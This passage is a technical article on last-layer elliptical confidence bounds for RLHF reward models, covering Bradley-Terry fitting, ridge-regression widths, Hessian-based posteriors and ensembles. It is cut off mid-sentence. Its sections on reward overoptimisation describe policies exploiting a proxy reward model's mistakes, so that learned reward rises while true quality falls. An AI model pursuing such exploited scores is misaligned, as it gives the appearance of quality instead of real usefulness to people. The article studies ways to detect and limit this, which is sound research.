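# Last-layer elliptical confidence bounds for reward models

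## Reward models, their last layer and overoptimisation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers then train language models to produce responses that score highly. A last-layer elliptical confidence bound puts a margin of error on each score. The method comes from the theory of linear bandits, which studies repeated choice among options whose payoffs are a linear function of known features. It suits reward models because their last step is linear. The margin is narrow for responses that resemble those in the training data and wide for responses that do not. The bound is called elliptical because the final-layer weights that remain plausible given the data form an ellipsoid. Developers can subtract a multiple of the margin from each score to discourage responses whose high scores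 rest on little evidence, or add it to encourage exploration of responses for which there is little evidence.

### From human choices to a trained policy

Reward models are mostly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train models that summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). OpenAI later used much the same method to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

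The recipe starts from a language model that can predict text. Engineers fine-tune it on human-written answers to get a first policy, a rule π(y | x) that assigns a probability to every response y to a prompt x. They sample several responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit a reward model to those choices. Then they adjust the policy by reinforcement learning, often with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), so that its responses earn more reward.

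InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Its labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. A raw count of comparisons can therefore overstate the evidence in a dataset, which matters for any method that derives confidence from the amount of training data.

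Choices carry no numbers, so a statistical model has to link them to scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a true reward r\*(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r\*(x, y₁) − r\*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero makes the choice a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit a reward model r, engineers minimise the average log-loss over all pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

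L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

The loss is 0.13 when the model ranks a pair correctly with a reward gap of 2, and 2.13 when it ranks the pair incorrectly with the same gap. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect it. Stiennon and colleagues chose the constant so that the human-written reference summaries had an average reward of zero.

In the reinforcement-learning step the policy does not maximise the reward alone. The quantity it maximises is, for each response,

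r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. Averaged over responses, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

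Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. This is the structure of a contextual bandit, so bandit theory applies. The theory matters less where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their survey for statisticians *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, regard such verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since helpfulness, tone and style have no automatic checker.

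### The linear head

To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model and remove its final layer, which turns an internal vector into a score for every word-piece in the vocabulary. In its place they put a single vector of weights. If h(x, y) is the vector that the network computes just before this point, the last-layer embedding, and w is the new weight vector, the linear head, then

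r(x, y) = wᵀh(x, y).

The embedding has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, 8,192 in LLaMA 70B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues. Preference datasets contain tens of thousands of comparisons or more. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) trained its reward models on the Anthropic HH dialogues, which contain about 170,000. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, used sets of 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and some of its starting models had already been trained on 26 million.

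With 4,096 weights and 62,000 comparisons, there are about 15 comparisons per weight on average, but they are spread unevenly over the directions. Some directions vary in almost every pair, but others vary in so few that the data provide little information about their weights.

Substituting the linear form into the Bradley-Terry model turns the reward gap into wᵀ[h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)]. If h is fixed, fitting w is logistic regression on embedding differences, which has a long-established theory of standard errors. In practice, training usually adjusts the whole network along with the head, so the comparisons used to fit w also shape h. The elliptical method ignores this dependence and treats the trained network's embeddings as if they had been fixed in advance.

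### What happens when a policy optimises a learned reward

Training pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores highly by mistake. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward while true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it with a set-up that most later work has copied. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised each policy against one of these proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for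 the same responses.

The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score;
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here β is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so a smaller β means a later and higher peak. β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. The team chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, about 6 units of KL divergence, and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 units.

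If the proxy score were the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed, choosing a high proxy score would select partly for noise. The expected true reward would then rise by only Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) for each unit of proxy reward, but it would never fall. Since the gold reward does fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or another mechanism is at work.

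Liu and colleagues point to a shift in the distribution of responses. A reward model can be accurate on the kind of responses in its training set and still fail on those that an optimised policy produces, which may have been rare or absent in training. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal this failure, because the held-out pairs come from the training distribution. If this shift causes much of the damage, a measure of how far a response lies from the training data might detect it.

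The KL penalty also measures distance, but more crudely. It compares the policy with its starting point and takes no account of what the reward model has seen. Rewording that leaves quality unchanged can increase the KL divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and barely increase it. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner along the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, without raising the curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) did eliminate overoptimisation with a KL penalty alone, but this required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

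More comparison data raises the gold reward a policy can reach, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward a policy reached at any level of optimisation grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for linear growth in M. Growth as log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. A 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

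They also proved a ceiling. In a simplified model where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, no policy can gain more than

s√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over its starting point, where K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The ceiling applies however one uses the comparisons. An uncertainty penalty could prevent the decline after the peak, but within this model it could not lift the peak above the ceiling. The model treats the rewards of different responses as independent, however, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. A linear head assumes the opposite, that what it learns about one response carries over to others with similar embeddings.

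The versions of the gold-model test differ mainly in size and in how they imitate human inconsistency.

| Experiment | Gold model | Proxy models | Comparisons | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B | 3M to 3B | 100,000 | none |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B | 7M to 1.3B | 46,000 | none, or 25% of labels wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13B | 7B | half of each human dataset, relabelled | Bradley-Terry sampling plus 30% random mislabelling |
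| Aouad and colleagues | 70B | 0.6B to 4B | up to 300,000 | none, or Bradley-Terry sampling |

The set-up makes true quality measurable at every step, which would be too expensive with human judgement. However, the gold model is also a neural network with a scalar output, so it may share systematic errors with the proxy, and its preferences are certainly more consistent than those of a crowd of labellers. Methods that succeed in this set-up therefore still need to be tested with people.

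### Scarce data and noisy labels

People disagree about which response is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, 33.6% of the labels changed.

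This kind of noise differs from a shortage of data. *RewardUQ* separates the two with a standard identity. Let Y be the label of a comparison and θ the unknown parameters of the reward model. Then

Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ]).

The term Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) is the epistemic uncertainty. It is large when reward models that fit the data equally well predict different preferences, and it shrinks as relevant comparisons accumulate. The term E_θ(Var[Y | θ]) is the aleatoric uncertainty. It is the randomness that would remain in the label even if the true rewards were known, so more data can't remove it.

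When two summaries are equally good, labellers split evenly between them. Ten thousand more labels would show more precisely that the gap between them is zero, but wouldn't make the next label any easier to predict. The reverse is true of a response in a language missing from the dataset. Readers of that language might all agree about it, but the reward model has no basis for its score.

The elliptical margin accounts only for uncertainty from limited data. In its usual form, it depends on the embeddings of the training responses but not on their labels, so a topic on which labellers always disagree gets the same margin as one on which they are unanimous, provided the embeddings are the same. Some reward models use a different technique to capture label noise, predicting a variance alongside each score. The margin also does not detect consistent bias. If labellers reliably favoured long answers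 over correct ones, more of their labels would narrow the margin without correcting the scores.

### One reward model or several

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights of the head and the order of the examples. They used either the lowest of the five scores or the mean minus a multiple of the variance as the reward. With best-of-n sampling, neither method led to overoptimisation, even at n = 12,500. With PPO, both reduced overoptimisation, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to remove the rest. Disagreement among reward models evidently helps identify where their scores are wrong.

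An ensemble of reward models takes a lot of memory and computation. PPO with a KL penalty already needs the policy, a copy of the starting policy, a value network that predicts future reward, and the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, value network and reward model the same size. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model of 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes and five of them take 70, most of the memory of one of the 80-gigabyte processors that Zhang and colleagues used. A team with a fixed budget would have to use smaller reward models, which tend to be worse. Small trainable adapters on a shared network save memory, but every response still has to pass through each adapter in turn.

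Coste and colleagues answer that fine-tuning five copies takes little compute compared with pretraining one larger model. That is true, but it doesn't solve the memory problem during policy optimisation. Several of the methods that *RewardUQ* reviews are ensembles of many small heads trained on the embedding of one network, which need little extra memory. The case for the elliptical margin is therefore strongest in comparison with ensembles of whole models, since any advantage over ensembles of heads has to come from the quality of the estimate.

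Zhang and colleagues argue that a shortage of comparisons should cause errors in a reward model's last layer, or head, because the head's weights are learned only from preference data. The network already has general-purpose embeddings from pretraining on vast amounts of text. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because preference training also changes the embeddings. If it holds well enough, one trained reward model and one matrix computed from its training embeddings would be enough to put a margin of error on every score. The question is whether the geometry of the last layer can be used to identify unreliable scores.

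## The elliptical width and what it measures

The geometry is easiest to follow if people rate responses one at a time instead of comparing them. Suppose that each of n responses has a known embedding hᵢ with d entries, and that its rating sᵢ is a linear function of the embedding plus random noise:

sᵢ = w\*ᵀhᵢ + εᵢ.

The true weights w\* are unknown, the noise εᵢ has mean zero, and fitting the weights leaves the embeddings unchanged. For a new response with embedding h, the elliptical width measures how loosely these n ratings constrain its reward, w\*ᵀh.

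### The margin of error

Ridge regression estimates w\* by finding the w that minimises Σᵢ(sᵢ − wᵀhᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². The positive number λ sets a penalty on large weights. The solution depends on the feature covariance

Λ = λI + Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ,

where hᵢhᵢᵀ is the d × d table of products of the entries of hᵢ. (Strictly, Λ is an uncentred second-moment matrix, because the formula does not subtract the mean embedding.) The estimate is ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ sᵢhᵢ, and the elliptical width of h is

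√(hᵀΛ⁻¹h).

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, show in a few lines why this quantity governs the error. Substituting the formula for the ratings into the estimate gives

ŵ − w\* = Λ⁻¹(Σᵢ εᵢhᵢ − λw\*).

The first term in the bracket is the effect of noise, and the second is the pull towards zero from the ridge penalty. The error in the predicted reward is hᵀ(ŵ − w\*), which equals the inner product of Λ^(−1/2)h and Λ^(1/2)(ŵ − w\*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

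|hᵀŵ − hᵀw\*| ≤ √(hᵀΛ⁻¹h) × √((ŵ − w\*)ᵀΛ(ŵ − w\*)).

The first factor is the width, which anyone with the training embeddings can compute. The second is unknown because w\* is unknown, but it is the same for every response. Bandit theory gives a confidence radius B that the second factor exceeds with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the error at h is at most B times the width.

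With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid (w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) ≤ B², which is centred on ŵ. The lowest reward that the ellipsoid allows at h is the score hᵀŵ minus the margin B × width, and the highest is the score plus the margin.

If w\* lies in the ellipsoid, the margin holds for every possible h at once. This matters for reward models because a policy in training searches many responses for high scores. A margin that holds with 95% probability for a response picked in advance could easily fail for one found by that search.

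### Directions with much data and little data

The matrix Λ has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d, which serve as natural axes for the data. Let mₖ = Σᵢ(vₖᵀhᵢ)² be the amount of data along axis vₖ. Then

width² = Σₖ (vₖᵀh)² / (mₖ + λ).

Each axis contributes the squared component of h along it, divided by the data there plus λ.

With two dimensions, λ = 1, 100 training responses with embedding (1, 0) and one with embedding (0, 1), the feature covariance is diag(101, 2). The width of (1, 0) is √(1/101), or about 0.10, and that of (0, 1) is √(1/2), or about 0.71. For (1, 1), the squared width is 1/101 + 1/2, which gives a width of about 0.71 again. The two axes contribute equally to that embedding's squared length, but the poorly covered axis contributes 98% of its squared width. One more observation at (0, 1) would reduce the width there to 0.58, while one more at (1, 0) would barely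 change any of the three widths.

The axes need not match the entries of the embedding. Suppose instead that all 100 training responses have the embedding (1, 1), perhaps because every long response in the dataset is also polite. Each entry has then appeared 100 times, so checking each feature separately would show no gap in the data. But the ratings can only be used to estimate the sum of the two weights, not how it divides between length and politeness. The width is therefore 0.10 for (1, 1) but 1.41 for (1, −1), a response that is long and rude.

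In a direction with no data, the width is ‖h‖/√λ. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 raises the width of a unit embedding in such a direction from 1 to 10, but raises the width of (1, 0) in the first example only from 0.0995 to 0.1. The choice of λ therefore matters most for the unfamiliar responses that the width is meant to flag. The radius in the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues includes a term √λ‖w\*‖ that compensates for this, because in an empty direction the product of that term and the width is ‖w\*‖‖h‖ for any λ. Developers who tune the multiplier by hand lose this compensation and have to tune λ as well.

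The ridge penalty λ can also be treated as extra data. *Fast Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition by Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (Fahrbach, Ghadiri and Fu, 2021) uses the fact that ridge regression gives the same answer as ordinary least squares on a dataset with d additional rows. Each of these rows has length √λ, lies along one coordinate axis and has a rating of zero. With λ = 1, the lone observation at (0, 1) is joined by one invented observation at the same point, whose zero rating pulls the second weight towards zero.

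### Posterior standard deviation and leverage

The width also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that the noise is normal with variance σ², and that each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²/λ. The posterior over the weights is then normal with mean ŵ and covariance σ²Λ⁻¹, so the posterior standard deviation of the reward at h is σ times the width. Here λ is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, so a small λ corresponds to a prior that allows large weights.

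A new rating at h would also contain noise, so its variance is σ² × width² + σ². *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) identifies the first term with epistemic uncertainty and the second with aleatoric uncertainty, the split that *RewardUQ* makes for comparisons. According to *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, the total never rises as observations accumulate, and it approaches σ² as their number goes to infinity. That limit requires the new observations to cover every direction in which h has a component. In the first example, a million more responses at (1, 0) would leave the width of (0, 1) at 0.71.

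*Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) applies the same model to neural networks, where the posterior has an exact formula if the features are fixed. *RewardUQ* includes a version for reward models with a normal prior on the linear head, but the posterior is approximate because the data are comparisons rather than ratings.

The Bayesian and bandit versions use the same width but different multipliers. A 95% posterior interval for a single response extends 1.96σ times the width to either side. An ellipsoid that contains the whole weight vector with 95% posterior probability needs a multiplier of 2.45σ in two dimensions, and the multiplier grows with the dimension.

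With λ = 0, the squared width of a training example is what statisticians have long called its leverage, the amount by which its own prediction rises when its rating rises by one point. Alaoui and Mahoney extended the idea to ridge regression in *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees* (2014), where high scores mark the data points that "stick out". In the first example, raising the lone rating at (0, 1) by one point raises the prediction there by half a point, while raising one of the 100 ratings at (1, 0) by one point raises the prediction there by about 0.01. A wide margin thus indicates that a prediction depends on very few ratings and is sensitive to their noise.

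The ridge leverages of the training examples sum to the effective dimension, which is at most d. Here the total is 100/101 + 1/2, or about 1.49, so the data determine roughly one and a half of the two weights.

A formula in *Ridge Leverage Score Sampling for ℓₚ Subspace Approximation* (2024) gives perhaps the most useful intuition for reward models. It implies that the squared width is the largest value of

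(wᵀh)² / (Σᵢ(wᵀhᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²)

over all nonzero vectors w. Think of w as a change to the fitted weights. The numerator is the squared change in the score at h, and the sum in the denominator is the total squared change in the scores of the training responses. A large width means that some change of weights would greatly alter the score at h while hardly affecting the training scores. The training data cannot rule out such a change, so they provide little support for the score.

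### Origins in linear bandits

The width became widely used through systems that have to choose and learn at the same time. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, an algorithm for choosing articles on Yahoo's front page. For each article, LinUCB fits a ridge regression with λ = 1 that predicts the chance of a click from features of the reader and the article. It adds a bonus to each prediction, equal to a constant α times the width, and shows the article with the highest total. An article that few similar readers have seen gets a large bonus, and showing it produces data that shrink the bonus. On records of more than 33 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit algorithm that ignored the features.

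Li and colleagues also related the width to information. Observing a response with embedding h reduces the entropy of the posterior over the weights by ½ ln(1 + width²). In the diag(101, 2) example, another observation at (0, 1) would reduce the entropy by 0.20 nats, and another at (1, 0) by only 0.005.

The underlying idea is older. Li and colleagues credit Auer's LinRel algorithm with the same approach to linear payoffs. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the theory of optimal experimental design, which dates to at least 1960. Experimenters in that field choose measurements before they see any results, so they need a measure of uncertainty that depends only on the inputs.

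The proof of LinUCB's confidence interval wrongly assumed that clicks were independent given the features. The algorithm used past clicks to decide which article to show next, so the features in Λ depended on earlier noise. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues noted that several research groups had made this mistake. They proved a bound that holds at every step simultaneously, even when each choice depends on everything observed before it. Their correction changed the radius but not the width. The same dependence arises in RLHF if developers use a reward model trained on earlier labels to decide which responses people should label next.

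### The cost of computing it

Building Λ takes about nd² multiplications and inverting it takes on the order of d³, but both are done only once for a finished reward model. Each new response then requires multiplying a d × d matrix by a vector, which takes about d² operations. For LLaMA 7B, whose embedding has 4,096 entries, that is 17 million multiplications. The network itself performs roughly 7 billion for every word-piece it reads, so the width adds very little to the computation needed for a score. The inverse matrix occupies 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with 14 gigabytes for each extra 7-billion-parameter model in an ensemble.

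If new data arrive, there is no need to invert the matrix again. Adding one observation with embedding g changes the inverse to

Λ⁻¹ − (Λ⁻¹g gᵀΛ⁻¹) / (1 + gᵀΛ⁻¹g),

which again takes about d² operations. Tuyls and colleagues use this rank-one update to select varied responses from a language model one after another, first compressing the embeddings to 512 dimensions. Li and colleagues suggest a simpler saving, which is to update Λ at every step but recompute its inverse only periodically.

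Under the update, an observation at g reduces the squared width at h by (hᵀΛ⁻¹g)²/(1 + gᵀΛ⁻¹g). This reduction is never negative, so new data cannot increase a width if the features are fixed. It is zero when hᵀΛ⁻¹g is zero, as it is for (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first example. The margin can still widen in that case, because the radius that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive grows slowly as observations accumulate.

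### Width, distance and predicted reward

Ranking responses by width can give a quite different order from ranking them by distance from the training data. In the table, which continues the diag(101, 2) example, we assume that the estimated weights are (3, 0.2).

| Embedding | Width | Euclidean distance to nearest training embedding | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 3.0 |
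| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 3.2 |
| (5, 0) | 0.50 | 4 | 15.0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The embedding (0, 1) exactly matches a training example, yet its width is greater than that of (5, 0), which is four units from the nearest one. This ranking is correct if the reward is linear, because 100 ratings determine the slope along the first axis well enough to extrapolate, while a single noisy rating leaves the reward at (0, 1) uncertain. If the reward levels off somewhere between (1, 0) and (5, 0), the ranking is badly wrong, and distance to the nearest training example would be a better measure of uncertainty.

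The width is also distinct from the predicted reward. The embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1) receive almost the same score, but one has seven times the width of the other. Doubling an embedding doubles both its score and its width, so a large width can come from a long embedding in a familiar direction as well as from an unfamiliar direction.

The closest relative of the width is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard tool for detecting outliers. For a mean embedding h̄ and a sample covariance matrix S, its square is

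D² = (h − h̄)ᵀS⁻¹(h − h̄).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h lies from the average embedding, in units of the spread of the data, whereas the width measures from zero. Consider 100 one-dimensional embeddings with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and let λ = 1. An embedding of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of about 10 but a width of 0. A linear model without a constant term gives it a reward of zero whatever the weights, so uncertainty about the weights creates no uncertainty about its reward. An embedding of 10 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 and a width of 0.10. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) interprets the Bayesian variance as high where inputs are improbable under a Gaussian fitted to the training data. Since Λ is uncentred, that Gaussian peaks at zero, which may be far from the embedding of any real response.

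Adding a constant term to the model brings the two measures together. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves that, with a constant term and no ridge penalty, the leverage of a training example is

1/n + D²/(n − 1).

The remaining difference is that the width depends on the sample size. With 100 examples, an embedding at a Mahalanobis distance of 3 has a width of 0.32. With 10,000 examples from the same distribution, the distance is still 3, but the width is 0.03. The distance measures how unusual a response is, while the width measures how precisely the data determine its reward, so an unusual response can have a small width if the dataset is large enough.

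### Labels and the direction of the error

The width does not depend on what the ratings turn out to be, so developers can calculate how much a batch of ratings would reduce it before paying for any of them. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) observes that in Bayesian linear regression, the variance after adding new examples likewise does not depend on their labels.

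However, the width cannot reveal a poor fit. Suppose responses at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) receive ratings of 1, 2 and 1. Unless the noise is large, these ratings are evidence against a linear reward, but the widths are the same as they would be for ratings of 1, 2 and 3. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) makes a similar point about leverage, which does not depend on the relationship between inputs and outputs.

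The width also bounds the size of an error without indicating its direction. In the diag(101, 2) example, if the true reward at (0, 1) is 1 but its only rating is 0.4, ridge regression halves that rating and predicts 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. Subtracting one width lowers the score to −0.51 and nearly doubles the error. If the rating were 3 instead, the prediction would be 1.5, and subtracting one width would lower it to 0.79, which is closer to the true reward.

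The argument for subtracting the width depends on selection. A policy trained to maximise the score will tend to produce responses whose scores are too high, and large overestimates are more likely where the width is large. For a response picked without regard to its score, there is no reason to expect an overestimate. In fact, the ridge penalty pulls predictions towards zero, most strongly where data are scarce, so a good response of an unfamiliar kind will on average score too low.

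## Widths from pairwise comparisons

Most reward models learn from choices instead of ratings. With a linear head, the Bradley-Terry model makes each choice depend on the reward gap m = wᵀu, where

u = h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)

is the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The number m is the margin of the pair. Anything that the two responses have in common cancels from u, so the choice provides no information about it. The matrix behind the width should therefore sum the outer products uuᵀ instead of hhᵀ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use this matrix in their error bounds. Swapping the two responses turns u into −u and leaves uuᵀ unchanged, so the matrix depends on which responses people compared but not on which they preferred.

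### How much one choice reveals

The loss on one pair is −log σ(m). Its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − σ(m))u, and differentiating again gives σ(m)(1 − σ(m))uuᵀ. Summing over pairs and adding a ridge penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

H = λI + Σᵢ σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)) uᵢuᵢᵀ.

The Hessian measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the comparisons determine the weights well in that direction.

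The factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 for a margin of 0, 0.10 for a margin of 2 and 0.007 for a margin of 5. When labellers pick the same response 99% of the time, one more such choice does little to distinguish a margin of 5 from a margin of 6. A direct rating of the margin with a noise variance of 1 would add uuᵀ in full, so a comparison adds at most a quarter as much.

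The Hessian leads to a posterior distribution for w through the Laplace approximation, which *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), an application to models of benchmark results, credits to MacKay (1992). With a normal prior of variance 1/λ on each weight, the penalised loss is the negative log of the posterior, up to a constant. At the fitted weights ŵ its gradient is zero, so close to ŵ the loss is approximately its minimum plus

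½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ).

Exponentiating the negative of this expression gives a normal distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The posterior standard deviation of the reward gap between two responses with embeddings h and h′ is then

√((h − h′)ᵀH⁻¹(h − h′)),

which is an elliptical width with H in place of Λ. No separate noise variance appears, because the Bradley-Terry model already fixes how noisy the labels are.

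In principle the same steps work for every parameter of the network, but *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies them only to the last layer. This is because the full Hessian has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters, and it may have negative eigenvalues, in which case its inverse is not a valid covariance. The paper's reward model, built on a 70-million-parameter language model, has a head of only about 512 weights, so the head's Hessian can be computed exactly. For a linear head the loss is convex, so any positive λ makes H invertible.

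The normal approximation is worst when a few comparisons all go the same way. If all five labellers prefer the response with more of some trait, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on that trait grows. The true posterior then has a long tail towards large weights, while the approximation is symmetric.

When InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine responses, the ranking gave 36 pairs, but all 36 difference vectors were linear combinations of only eight of them. Zhu and colleagues show that when engineers split rankings into pairs, the large-sample covariance of ŵ is H⁻¹GH⁻¹ rather than the inverse Hessian H⁻¹. The matrix G records how the gradients of pairs from the same ranking vary together. Using H⁻¹ alone treats the 36 choices as independent.

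### Dropping the weights

The factors σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) depend on ŵ. Whenever new labels change ŵ, every factor changes and engineers have to recompute the whole sum. This is a nuisance for Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, whose method repeatedly uses the current widths to decide which pairs people should label next. Their theoretical algorithm uses H, but the version they ran uses the unweighted matrix

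Λ = λI + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

to which each new pair simply adds a term. *RewardUQ* follows them.

Dropping the weights can only narrow the width, since every weight is at most ¼. The weighted width is at most √κ times the unweighted one, where κ is the largest value of 1/[σ(m)(1 − σ(m))] over the pairs, because H − Λ/κ has no negative eigenvalues. The factor √κ is 2 if every margin is zero and about 12 if the largest margin is 5. Das and colleagues remark that dropping the weights does not affect their theoretical result, which is true because their proof already includes this factor.

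The narrowing varies by direction, so developers can't fully correct it by tuning the multiplier. Suppose that 100 pairs each contain a polite response and an insulting one, where u = (1, 0) is the polite response minus the insulting one, and labellers choose the polite response 98 times. In another 100 pairs, the responses differ by (0, 1) because only one of them uses bullet points, and labellers split evenly. With λ = 1, the unweighted width is 0.10 in both directions. The fitted margin for politeness is about 3, so each of those pairs has a weight of only 0.05, and the weighted width is 0.42. For bullet points, the weighted width is 0.20. Doubling the unweighted widths would correct the width for bullet points but leave the width for politeness at about half its proper size. The labels establish that insults are bad but are much less precise about how bad, which matters when a policy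 can trade politeness for another rewarded trait.

Das and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method, which pairs a carefully chosen answer with a random one. Labellers would almost always prefer the chosen answer, so the label would reveal little. The weighted matrix gives such comparisons less weight, whereas the unweighted one counts them in full.

The weights have their own weakness, since they rely on fitted margins. An overfitted reward model has inflated margins on its training pairs, which would make the weights too small and the widths too large. Still, the computational reason for dropping the weights applies only when labels keep arriving. When a policy trains against a finished reward model, computing H takes one pass through the comparisons, the same as computing Λ.

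### Choosing a reference point

People compare only responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged, so c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, cannot be determined from the comparisons.

If each response has its own score, with no shared features, the sum of uuᵀ is the Laplacian matrix of a graph in which responses are nodes and comparisons are edges. Zhu and colleagues point out that for a single prompt this matrix always has an eigenvalue of zero, and the corresponding eigenvector raises all scores equally. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), the Hessian has the same form with a weight on each edge. With many prompts, the graph has at least one disconnected piece per prompt, and each piece contributes one zero eigenvalue.

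A linear head scores responses to every prompt with the same weights, but no comparison tests whether scores for different prompts are on a common scale. A policy only needs to choose among responses to the prompt it has received, and shifting all of their scores by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Uncertainty about this shift should not affect the choice either, but the width √(hᵀΛ⁻¹h) includes that uncertainty.

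Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt and two responses, whose embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first weight. With λ = 0.01 and a single comparison, the width of (1, 1) is about 10, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. But the two responses differ only in a direction that the data do cover. Their solution is to subtract a reference vector v from every embedding, which gives the width

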